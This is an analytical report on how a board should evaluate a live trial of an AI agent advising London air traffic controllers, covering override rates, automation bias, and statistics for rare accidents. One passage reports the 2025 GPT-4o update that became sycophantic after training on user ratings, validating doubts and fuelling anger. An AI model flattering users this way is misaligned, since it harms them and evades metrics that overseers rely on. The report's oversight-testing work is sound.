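Suppose the agent recommends that an aircraft climb through the level of another aircraft crossing its path. The controller sees the problem, rejects the advice and turns the first aircraft instead. No alert sounds and the two aircraft pass 9 miles apart. The board has to decide whether this counts as a safety event.

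There is a reasonable case that bad advice from the AI system does not count as a safety event if a controller catches it. The trial tests an agent under supervision, and in such a case the supervision worked. If every catch counts as a safety event, the trial with the most vigilant controllers will look the most dangerous. Controllers who know that a rejection leads to an inquiry may also start making small changes to bad advice instead of rejecting it.

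But the risk depends on how often the agent is wrong as well as on how often the controller fails to notice:

rate of unsafe clearances = rate of unsafe recommendations × share that controllers miss

If 1 recommendation in 200 is unsafe and controllers miss 5 percent of those, they will issue one unsafe clearance for every 4,000 recommendations. If they become less attentive and miss half, they will issue one for every 400. The agent makes unsafe recommendations at the same rate in both cases, but a board that didn't count the ones controllers caught would not discover how high that rate was until the controllers had become less attentive.

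The board should count the event as an unsafe recommendation by the agent and a successful catch by the controller, but not as a loss of separation. It should also record how much time was left when the controller rejected the advice, since a catch with three minutes to spare is much more reassuring than one with twenty seconds. Even a long list of catches is limited evidence, because the mistakes that controllers catch are likely to be the obvious ones. To find the subtle ones, somebody has to review the recommendations that controllers accepted.

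Counting responses to recommendations also misses conflicts that the agent overlooks, because these produce no recommendation to override. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the aid did not flag. The board needs a separate count of conflicts for which the agent made no timely recommendation.

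### Efficiency and procedure

Efficiency is part of a controller's job. *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks* (2025) summarises international rules that task controllers to prevent collisions, expedite traffic and keep it orderly. The London board would also want to know if the agent's benefits were too small to justify any risk.

Data on fuel burn and delay accumulate quickly, but changes in either are hard to attribute to the agent. A strong tailwind saves more fuel than a well-timed climb, and a trial restricted to quiet hours will have little delay to reduce. The board could address much of this problem by randomly choosing which of the permitted days to use the agent, then comparing days with and without it. Differences in weather would tend to even out, but only over many days.

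Procedural metrics cover what neighbouring sectors and pilots rely on. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* reports that in Hawk's first examination, one aircraft missed its agreed exit level by enough to involve two other sectors above. The London sector's own count of losses of separation would not show this problem. But a good record on exit levels is weak evidence of safety, since Falcon was marked satisfactory for coordination but failed on safety in the same round.

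To assess conformity with CAP 493, the Civil Aviation Authority's manual for controllers, the board should check the agent's recommendations rather than the clearances. Controllers issue the clearances and will normally correct any breach, so the clearances could conform to the manual even if the agent's recommendations often do not.

A fall in the number of instructions is not evidence of safer control, because the number can also fall when commands are combined. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) train an agent to make small adjustments of heading or level, with a penalty for frequent instructions, and the agent learns to issue commands in short bursts. Separate software then combines each burst into a single clearance, so that three small left turns, for example, become one larger one. In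 their navigation experiments, this greatly reduced the number of instructions compared with using the penalty alone. Fewer clearances help a controller who has to read them over the radio, but the aircraft may fly much the same path.

The board could measure how many minutes before the predicted conflict each recommendation appears. This timing is harder to improve by repackaging the recommendations. Even correct advice is a problem if it comes too late for the controller to check.

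### Why efficiency must not offset safety in one score

A weighted score that combines these metrics helps developers compare versions of an agent, but it is a poor criterion for a live trial. It allows better results on other metrics to offset losses of separation, usually without anyone having discussed what trade-off is acceptable.

Suppose a board subtracts 50 tonnes of fuel from the agent's score for each extra loss of separation. If the agent saves 10 kilograms per flight, it saves 200 tonnes over 20,000 flights, so it could cause three extra losses of separation and still finish 50 tonnes ahead. An efficient agent saves a little fuel on every flight, while losses of separation are rare, so almost any efficient agent would pass a long enough trial.

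Safety and efficiency are also linked through traffic volume. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) notes that more conflicts can be expected if more flights pass through the same airspace in the same time. An agent may therefore gain efficiency by reducing safety, and a single score for both would hide this trade-off.

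Aviation trades safety against efficiency all the time. A minimum separation of 10 miles would be safer than 5, and an empty sky would be safer still. Regulators made this trade for everyone in advance when they set the minimum. A trial board should not reopen it to suit one agent's results, particularly since the airlines save the fuel and the passengers carry the risk.

In the framework of Stroeve and colleagues, assessors separately rate ten areas of performance, including safety, security, human factors and efficiency, as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable. A single unacceptable rating stops a design from advancing. Assessors may weigh a tolerable rating against strengths in other areas, but too many tolerable ratings also stop the design. If the evidence doesn't settle which of two ratings applies, assessors record both, and the uncertainty may prevent a verdict.

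Good efficiency could still be used to excuse safety that is rated only tolerable. The London board should prevent this by requiring the agent to pass every safety metric, regardless of its other results. Efficiency can then help decide whether a safe agent is worth having.

### Workload, data and unfamiliar traffic

Some metrics describe the conditions under which the agent and the controller work. They are useful mainly because they can change before anything goes wrong.

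Experimental evidence supports monitoring workload. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students handled simulated air traffic with automation that missed 6 of 30 conflicts. Every three minutes the simulation paused and the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. Students were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict the automation had missed when their workload rating was one point above their own average, and 1.4 times less likely when their fatigue rating was one point above their own average.

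Nobody can pause live traffic every three minutes, so the London board would have to rely on ratings at the end of each session, which come too late to prevent a mistake in that session. The board should compare each controller's ratings with that controller's usual rating, because the workload effect appeared within individuals, not between them. Trust ratings look less usable, because students in this experiment did better when their trust was above its usual level, whereas an earlier study by the same research group found that rising trust slowed people down.

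The quality of the input data needs its own metric because the agent was trained on clean, complete data. In live use, a radar gap or an out-of-date flight plan could make its advice unreliable with no obvious sign to the controller. If the software records the age and completeness of the data with every recommendation, the board can see whether unsafe advice came from the policy or from faulty input data, which retraining would not fix.

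The least proven metrics are those meant to detect unfamiliar traffic. One candidate is the policy's entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each action. It measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over the possible actions. With five actions, it runs from 0, when the policy puts all the probability on one action, to about 1.61, when all five are equally likely. High entropy might mean that the agent has met something new, or only that a left turn and a right turn would work equally well. Low entropy isn't a reliable sign of familiar traffic either, because a network can put nearly all its probability on a bad action in traffic unlike any it trained on.

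Detectors that compare live inputs with the training data avoid that problem, but the case study notes that the detector it recommends was designed for classification and would need adapting to a policy. Until someone has tested such a detector in the shadow trial, an alarm is a good reason to check the traffic, but the absence of an alarm offers little reassurance.

### What a rejection means

An override rate does not directly measure an agent's quality, because even experts reject good advice. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn) describes an earlier study in which researchers recorded how air traffic controllers solved conflicts and later showed them their own solutions as if a machine had produced them. The controllers rejected 25 percent. In the researchers' follow-up, 14 controllers each solved the same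 conflict four times, and only ten were fully consistent on any of the researchers' measures. Controllers might therefore override one in four recommendations from an agent that reasoned exactly as they do.

Controllers' past experience with an agent also affects the override rate. In sessions run by Procter and colleagues, one controller described building up an "increasing amount of negativity" towards an agent after it repeatedly failed to make an early plan. Some overrides may therefore be responses to an agent's earlier advice rather than its current advice.

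The board can learn more from overrides by grading them. In the Italian and Swedish simulations, the researchers distinguished between accepting the advice, adjusting it slightly (by five degrees, for example), turning the aircraft the other way, changing its level instead, and rejecting the advice outright. A slight adjustment usually reflects preference, while a turn in the opposite direction is more likely to mean that the controller saw something wrong. Controllers could explain the larger changes while watching a replay after the session.

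Acceptances can be just as hard to interpret. Stroeve and colleagues describe a prototype for Alicante airport that suggests the order in which aircraft should use the runway. Controllers accept a suggestion by following it, so the software can't distinguish a controller who relied on the advice from one who would have done the same anyway.

### Overrides fall from 20 percent to 2 percent

Suppose that controllers override 20 percent of recommendations in the first week and 2 percent in the eighth. The policy in the London trial is frozen, so the developers can't attribute the drop to an improvement in the system, as they could in many other trials. Unless they have changed the software, either the traffic has become easier or the controllers have changed.

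The controllers may have changed for the better, having learned that the agent's solutions work even when they look unusual, and stopped overriding them for style. Or they may have stopped checking. The override rate can't distinguish these explanations. For example, suppose the agent makes 1,000 recommendations each week, of which 20 are unsafe.

| | Unsafe ones overridden (of 20) | Safe ones overridden (of 980) | Override rate |
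|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 19 | 181 | 20% |
| Week 8, if controllers have learned the agent's style | 19 | 1 | 2% |
| Week 8, if controllers have stopped checking | 2 | 18 | 2% |

In the last row controllers accepted 18 unsafe recommendations. In the row above they accepted one.

The stronger automation bias is, the more worried the board should be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Some of the best recent evidence comes from *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial run in 2025, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically, and all could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations.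 For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases, so if it lowered scores only in those cases, the loss there was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 percent of each group consulted the model, which suggests that the effect on those who did was larger still.

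Griffiths and colleagues found a different drawback of automation in simulated air traffic. Half of their students had automation that resolved conflicts by itself, and half had automation that only highlighted possible ones. Both groups resolved about as many of the conflicts that the automation missed, but the students whose automation resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer. In that time, two aircraft flying towards each other at 450 knots would close by about 3 nautical miles, when the minimum separation is 5. The London agent lies somewhere between the two designs, since it proposes a solution but leaves the controller to issue it.

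By contrast, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The evidence was much weaker where experts performed a task from their own work, as London's controllers would. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reported both errors for one type of model, with over-reliance on wrong outputs at 27.4 percent and distrust of correct ones at 52.9 percent.

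Controllers may well be less prone to automation bias than students or online volunteers. But the physicians worked for only 75 minutes and the students used the automation for 90, so neither experiment tested the effect of two months of mostly good advice. The advice in the experiments was also wrong far more often than it should be from any agent fit for a live trial. The board can't rule out automation bias from published work and will have to test for it.

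### Telling the two explanations apart

The most direct test is an expert review of a random sample of the recommendations that controllers accepted. In the example above, a sample of 150 accepted recommendations from week 8 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one that was unsafe if controllers had stopped checking, and about a 15 percent chance if they had only learned the agent's style. Finding one would not prove that controllers had stopped checking, but it would justify reviewing the rest. These figures assume that experts recognise every unsafe recommendation, which is optimistic given how much instructors differed when they graded the same runs.

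The experts should see the traffic only up to the moment of the recommendation, because someone who knows that the aircraft passed safely will find it hard to call the advice unsafe. They should not know how the controller responded. They also should not know whether a clearance came from the agent or from a person, because controllers who answered Westin, Borst and Hilburn's questionnaires viewed a human source more favourably than automation. The sample should therefore include clearances that controllers devised themselves. These also give the board a baseline, since experts will probably object to some of them too.

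Another approach is to ask controllers what they would do before they see the recommendation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes counting how often a person then abandons a correct first judgement for a wrong output from the system. This isolates the influence of the advice, which counting accepted recommendations doesn't. However, *Trusting the Tool* points out that deciding first also reduces over-reliance, so controllers would be more careful during the test than in normal work. Deciding first also takes time that a busy controller may not have, so the board could use this approach in quiet periods or in the simulator.

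The simulator is also the only acceptable place to plant errors. The controllers will have faced planted errors there before the trial, and the board could repeat those sessions every few weeks. If a controller who caught every planted error in week 1 misses several in week 8, overrides have probably fallen because the controller is noticing fewer errors. If the controller still catches them all, that is encouraging but not conclusive, because people pay more attention when they know they are being tested.

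A lung pathology trial shows how the results could be organised. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) classified all 5,264 AI-assisted readings by whether the pathologist's diagnosis was right without the AI and whether it was right with it. In 9.1 percent of them, a wrong diagnosis became right with the AI's help. The model's displayed prediction was wrong in only 120 readings, so even this large trial provided fairly little evidence about how people handle bad advice. London will have the same problem if its agent performs well, which is a further reason to keep using planted errors.

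Response times are easy to collect but hard to interpret. A controller who accepts advice within a second has probably not checked it, but a quick acceptance can also mean real agreement. In one of the Swedish scenarios, controllers responded faster to advice modelled on their own habits than to advice modelled on the group's. The board could use very fast acceptances to choose which recommendations to review.

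The board should also check whether the interface is lowering the override rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. If accepting a suggestion takes one click and rejecting it takes four, the extra clicks may explain some of the fall in overrides from 20 percent to 2 percent.

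### Favourable figures and uneasy testers

Expert review will sometimes contradict the other metrics. OpenAI has described in unusual detail what it did when this happened in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update did well in the company's standard evaluations and in A/B tests, in which the company gives a small number of users the new version and compares their ratings and usage with those of other users. Some expert testers, however, had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between the metrics and the testers' judgement, and it launched the update because users seemed to like the model.

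The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was sycophantic, to the point of validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger or urging them to act on impulse. The company, which called the launch "the wrong call", changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

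Users' ratings easily pass three of the five tests, since they are plentiful and quick, and an A/B test can attribute changes in them to the update. But they don't track the harm, because people may enjoy flattery that is bad for them. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". An update could also earn good ratings without being safe. This one had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's reward, and the A/B tests then used the same kind of ratings to judge the result, so they were very unlikely to expose the problem. A London board that relied on route deviation would be making a similar mistake.

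The testers' warning was vague, which makes the decision to launch easier to understand. Some of them were more concerned about tone and style, none had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked it. If any expert's unease could block a launch, few systems would be launched. OpenAI still committed afterwards to blocking launches based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good, and to adding tests for sycophancy.

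A workable rule for the London board would be to treat unease as a reason to investigate. When a controller or the safety officer records a concern, experts would review the relevant traffic before the agent's next session, whatever the other metrics show. If they find a recognisable fault, the board can define a new metric for it, as OpenAI did with sycophancy.

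## What a short trial can show about rare accidents

If the London trial runs its full term without an accident, a short calculation gives the most the board can claim about accident risk from that record alone.

### Three divided by the exposure

Let λ be the accident rate per flight hour with the agent in use, and n the number of flight hours in the trial. If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none is exp(−λn). This chance is about 5 percent when λn = 3, or λ = 3/n. At any higher rate, a trial of this length would have at least one accident more than 95 percent of the time. After a trial with no accidents, statisticians therefore treat 3/n as a 95 percent upper bound on the accident rate, and call this the rule of three.

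In an invented example, the agent advises on 12 aircraft at a time, for 4 hours a day, over 180 days. That makes 720 hours of work in the sector and 8,640 flight hours. With no accident, the upper bound is 3/8,640, or about 3.5 accidents in 10,000 flight hours. If the target is 1 accident in 100 million flight hours (an illustrative figure, not an official one), the bound is about 35,000 times higher than the target. To reach the target this way, the board would need 300 million flight hours without an accident.

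The true accident rate may be far below this bound. But an accident-free trial does little to distinguish safe agents from unsafe ones. An agent that caused one accident per 10,000 flight hours would be 10,000 times worse than the target, yet it would have a 42 percent chance of finishing the trial without an accident.

An accident would be much more informative, because an agent that met the target would have only about a 1 in 11,600 chance of having one during the trial. A single accident would therefore be strong evidence that the agent misses the target, so a bad system can fail even a short trial. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. They found about 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average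 human rate. At that rate, 1,000 miles of driving would have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one crash.

Frequent events are also much easier to measure. At 30 recommendations an hour, the London trial would produce 21,600 recommendations. If 1 percent were unsafe, reviewers who judged all of them would find about 216, and the 95 percent interval for the rate would run from about 0.87 to 1.13 percent. Even a random sample of 2,000 would give an interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.5 percent. The board could therefore estimate the rate of unsafe recommendations fairly precisely, but it could not convert that into an accident rate, because nobody has established what fraction of unsafe recommendations lead to accidents.

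### When the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes that accidents are independent, conditions stay constant and nobody changes the system. It also assumes that the board set the trial's length in advance. A board that checks the results repeatedly and can stop the trial at any check needs other methods.

Accidents aren't independent if one fault can cause several. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that the driverless taxi company Waymo recalled its cars after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. The recall covered thousands of cars, presumably because they shared the software that handled closures badly. A large fleet collects miles quickly, but if none of its cars has encountered a closed ramp, all of them are untested there. The London agent's frozen policy has the same weakness, because it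 will repeat a mistake whenever the same traffic recurs. If accidents came in clusters of three on average, the rule would bound the rate of clusters at 3/n, so the bound on the rate of accidents would be 9/n.

Bad recommendations can also cluster, since one difficult aircraft may lead to four in a row. If every group of four were either all good or all bad, 21,600 recommendations would give only as much information as 5,400 independent ones, and the interval around 1 percent would be twice as wide.

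Software's reliability depends on the conditions in which it is used. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that the same product can be much more reliable at one site than at another. If thunderstorms affect 2 percent of the London trial's flight hours, the board has 173 flight hours of evidence about storms, and the upper bound on the accident rate in storms is 1.7 per 100 flight hours. If the operating envelope excludes storms, the trial provides no bound for them.

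If the developers retrain the agent halfway through, only 4,320 flight hours come from the new version, so the bound doubles to about 7 in 10,000. The earlier hours don't count even if the change was meant as an improvement. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix can increase unreliability without limit, and they see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time afterwards without the fix causing a failure.

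Even successful fixes improve reliability less and less, because testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first. In Littlewood and Strigini's test data from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

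### From flight software to driverless cars

Littlewood and Strigini wrote about requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for critical systems in civil aircraft. That requirement is less extreme than it looks, because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure.

If a tester has no evidence except failure-free running, and starts with no useful beliefs about the failure rate, a program that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the tester would first have to watch the program run for a billion hours without failing, which would take more than 110,000 years on one machine. By the same reasoning, 8,640 accident-free flight hours in the London trial would give the board an even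 chance of another 8,640 without an accident.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited the argument and judged it still valid, but objected to readers who had attributed to them a fixed numerical limit on the dependability anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the evidence, and it had moved because cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt then shifts to whether those tests are trustworthy.

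With 12 aircraft in the London sector, 1,000 copies of its digital twin, each running at 50 times real speed, could simulate 300 million flight hours in about three weeks. If none of those hours contained an accident, the rule of three would give the target rate, but only for a simulated sector without a working controller. If the board thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that the twin leaves out something that causes accidents, running it for longer will not reduce that doubt.

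*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, applied the same statistics to driverless cars. In 2013, the US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Showing that driverless cars were safer than human drivers would take much longer.

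| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles to show a rate no higher | Miles to show a rate 20 percent lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The last column shows the miles needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting that improvement if the cars really are 20 percent safer. With about 5 billion miles instead of 11 billion, the test for deaths would miss the improvement half the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would need other kinds of evidence.

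### What 271 million driverless miles can test

Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode when Kalra and Paddock wrote. The project later became Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to its safety data hub.

That is almost exactly RAND's 275 million, but passing RAND's test also requires that no one died over that distance. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths. Waymo says it still has too few miles to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes. Its total also combines many software releases. Waymo says this is common practice in vehicle safety research because dividing the miles would weaken the statistics. That is reasonable for measuring the fleet's overall effect, but it can't show that the newest release is as safe as the average one.

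The evidence is now strong for less severe outcomes. Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its figures work out at about 3 such crashes instead of 58, and about 183 instead of 1,024 for crashes with any reported injury. Differences this large take far fewer miles to show. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing a 50 percent improvement takes about a tenth of the distance needed to show RAND's 20 percent.

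*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), also finds fewer injury crashes, with 81 percent fewer per mile over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo because the other companies report their crashes but not their miles. The London board should therefore log exposure as carefully as events, including how many aircraft the agent was advising on at each moment.

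Small samples can still produce impressive percentages by chance. Waymo's hub lists 100 percent fewer serious-injury crashes in the Atlanta area, where the cars had driven 8.6 million miles. Local human drivers would average about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet as dangerous as they are would have had a 15 percent chance of recording none.

The result also depends on which events are counted. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports a death in Dallas in which, according to police, a car knocked a man into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo's hub includes crashes regardless of fault, so it would probably include a death like this in a city it covers. Someone assessing only the quality of the driving might leave it out. Because deaths are so rare, counting one instead of none would raise the distance a fleet needs to show that it is no worse than human drivers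 from about 275 million miles to about 435 million.

Mismatched units can also distort a comparison. According to the hub, the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A midair collision also involves two aircraft. If the London board counted accidents in the trial and compared them with a target for aircraft lost, the result could be wrong by a factor of two.

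### Starting from a prior

These calculations use only the record of operation. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2025) quotes Strigini as saying that RAND's conclusion is right if accident-free driving is the only evidence. But a board usually has other evidence, such as examinations, simulations and knowledge of the design, which it can combine with the trial's results using Bayesian inference.

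Before the trial, the board assigns a probability to each possible accident rate; together these probabilities are called the prior. After the trial, the board multiplies each probability by the chance of the observed result at that rate, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The rescaled products are the posterior, which gives the probability of each rate given that result.

Suppose, unrealistically, that only two accident rates are possible, one per 100 million flight hours for a good agent and one per 10,000 for a bad one. The good agent would almost certainly finish the London trial without an accident, and the bad one would do so 42 percent of the time. A board that was 50 percent sure it had the good agent would be 70 percent sure after a clean trial. One that started at 90 percent would rise to about 96 percent, and one that started at 10 percent would reach only 21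 percent. A board's confidence after a clean trial therefore depends mostly on its confidence beforehand.

It is hard to construct a prior that represents ignorance. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that the principle of indifference spreads the probability evenly over all possible values. If the board does this for accident rates between 0 and 1 per flight hour, it starts out 99 percent sure that the agent causes more than one accident every 100 hours.

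### The worst prior that fits what the board can justify

Few boards could defend a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible accident rate. Conservative Bayesian inference, developed by Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao, Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and colleagues, does not require one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that the assessor states only the knowledge that the evidence supports. Many priors are consistent with that knowledge, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable answer.

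Suppose the assessor can justify a confidence θ that the accident rate is no higher than some low value ε. The board wants to claim that the rate is no higher than p, which is larger than ε. After a clean trial of n flight hours, the least favourable prior puts all of the probability θ exactly at ε, the worst of the good rates. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p, where the claim is false but a clean trial is as likely as it can be. The board's confidence in its claim is then at least

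θ·exp(−εn) / [θ·exp(−εn) + (1 − θ)·exp(−pn)]

If the London board is 90 percent confident beforehand that the agent meets the target of 1 in 100 million, a clean trial raises its confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 to about 96 percent. But its confidence that the agent meets the target stays at 90 percent, because under the worst prior the other 10 percent sits just above the target, and the trial can't distinguish a rate there from one that meets the target.

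For less demanding claims, the method can save a lot of testing. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) argues that prior knowledge could help substantially if a vehicle's design allows strong expectations of safety before road testing. Suppose an assessor is already 90 percent confident that a driverless car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. By the formula above, 76 million miles without a death would give 95 percent confidence that the car's rate is no higher than the human rate, compared with 275 million under the rule of three. An assessor who starts with 50 percent confidence would save almost no testing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise says the method can make the amount of testing feasible if confidence is already relatively high.

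The London trial is too short even with this saving. If the board were already 90 percent confident that the agent's accident rate is at most a tenth of the target, it would still need about 83 million flight hours without an accident to be 95 percent confident that the agent meets the target, and the trial provides only 8,640 hours.

### Does the prior carry the conclusion?

A sceptic could object that the board's prior already assumed its conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini gave an example of this in 1993. They imagined a program that needed an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and had run for a thousand hours without failure in testing. They then calculated what chance of lasting a million hours someone must have given the program before the test to conclude afterwards that it met the requirement. The answer was 46 percent in one case and 49.9 percent in another.

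The conservative method has two advantages over simply feeling reassured by a clean trial, although the board must still find evidence for its prior elsewhere. The board has to state its prior, such as 90 percent confidence in a certain rate, so a regulator can ask for the evidence. The method also stops the board from choosing a favourable shape for the rest of the prior.

Littlewood and Strigini considered basing the starting confidence in a system on past successes of the same development method. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable product n times out of n, and the assessor began with no knowledge of its success rate, the expected chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes would give 90 percent. For learned agents that advise on live air traffic, n is zero and the formula gives 50 percent. At that level, the conservative method saves almost no testing.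 Experience with other agents might help if they were similar enough. But *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* warns that even small changes in a system's design can shift its behaviour and make earlier evidence unrepresentative, and no one has a good measure of how similar two trained policies are.

A better source of prior confidence might be a simple, separate safeguard, such as software that blocks any recommendation failing a basic separation check. Engineers can analyse a small program much more thoroughly than a neural network, but they would still have to show that it doesn't fail in the same situations as the agent. Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which separately developed versions of a program failed together more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for every version. If late flight-plan data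 misled both the agent and the safeguard, multiplying their separate failure rates would greatly underestimate the chance of both failing at once.

The objection therefore holds for the accident target, but not for everything the trial measures. Suppose one engineer expects 0.5 percent of recommendations to be unsafe and another expects 5 percent, each as firmly as if the estimate came from 1,000 recommendations. After a trial with 216 unsafe recommendations out of 21,600, their estimates are 0.98 and 1.18 percent, close enough to agree on most decisions. Suppose also that one expects an accident every 100 million flight hours and the other expects one every million, each as firmly as if they had seen one accident in that many hours. After 8,640 hours without an accident, their estimates still differ by a factor of about 99, down from 100.

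Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that if the evidence can't support a requirement, one option is to set a less stringent one, at least early in a system's life, and to treat this openly as a decision about acceptable risk. A less stringent requirement is easier to defend for a short trial than for permanent use. An agent ten times worse than the illustrative target would have less than 1 chance in 1,000 of causing an accident in 8,640 flight hours, so the board can justify the trial with a much weaker claim than it would need to use the agent in every sector for years.

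## How to set a threshold without a comparable trial

The board has to be able to say where each number came from, even for a less stringent requirement. Without an earlier trial to copy, it can take thresholds from current practice, official safety targets, first trials in other fields, expert judgement or simulation. It can also work backwards from the amount of harm it would tolerate. These approaches suit different metrics, so the London board would probably need several of them.

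### No worse than current practice

People already do the job the new system is supposed to help with, so their performance is an obvious standard. But no trial can show that two ways of working are exactly equal. The board therefore needs to set a margin for how much worse the new way can be and still be acceptable.

The Swedish breast-screening trial MASAI used both a margin and a fixed minimum. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, and only those scoring 10 went to two radiologists. One radiologist read nearly all the others, about 92 percent of the total, so the main worry was that a lone reader would miss cancers.

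*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a safety check that the researchers specified beforehand. The existing programme found about 5 cancers per 1,000 women. The researchers would calculate the rate in the AI group once 80,000 women had enrolled, and the study "could be halted" if that rate was only 3 per 1,000. The trial continued after radiologists in the AI group found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the group with two readers, and did 44 percent fewer readings.

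The minimum of 3 per 1,000 was loose. Lång and colleagues cite an analysis in which double reading found only 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 than single reading. Dropping the second reader might therefore lower the rate from 5 to about 4.6, well above the minimum. If the AI group's rate had been 3.1, the trial would have passed its safety check even though it found about 76 fewer cancers among 40,000 women than the old programme would have. The check also came after three quarters of the trial's eventual participants had enrolled, so it could have caught a severe failure only late.

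The researchers monitored the recall rate, the share of women called back for more tests, throughout the trial as an earlier warning sign. They wanted it to stay at or above 2.1 percent, its level in the six months before the trial, because a fall could mean that radiologists were missing cancers.

The margin applied to interval cancers, which are found between screenings after the earlier one missed them. The researchers weighed these cancers against radiologists' workload and decided to accept at most 20 percent more of them in the AI group. Every woman needed two years of follow-up, so the final results took until January 2026. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio is 0.88, with a 95 percent interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Because 1.18 is below 1.20,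 the trial met its margin.

With a margin of 15 percent, the trial would have failed on the same data. Even with the 20 percent margin, it passed only because the AI group had fewer interval cancers than the other group. If each group had had 88, roughly the average of the two, the upper end of the confidence interval would have been about 1.34, and the trial could not have ruled out a 20 percent increase, even with over 100,000 women.

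Losses of separation are rare in London. If the agent makes no difference to their rate, the board would need about 470 losses of separation with the agent and another 470 without it to have an 80 percent chance of ruling out a 20 percent increase. Ruling out a doubling would take about 33 with it and 33 without it, which is still far more than anyone should expect from one sector in six months.

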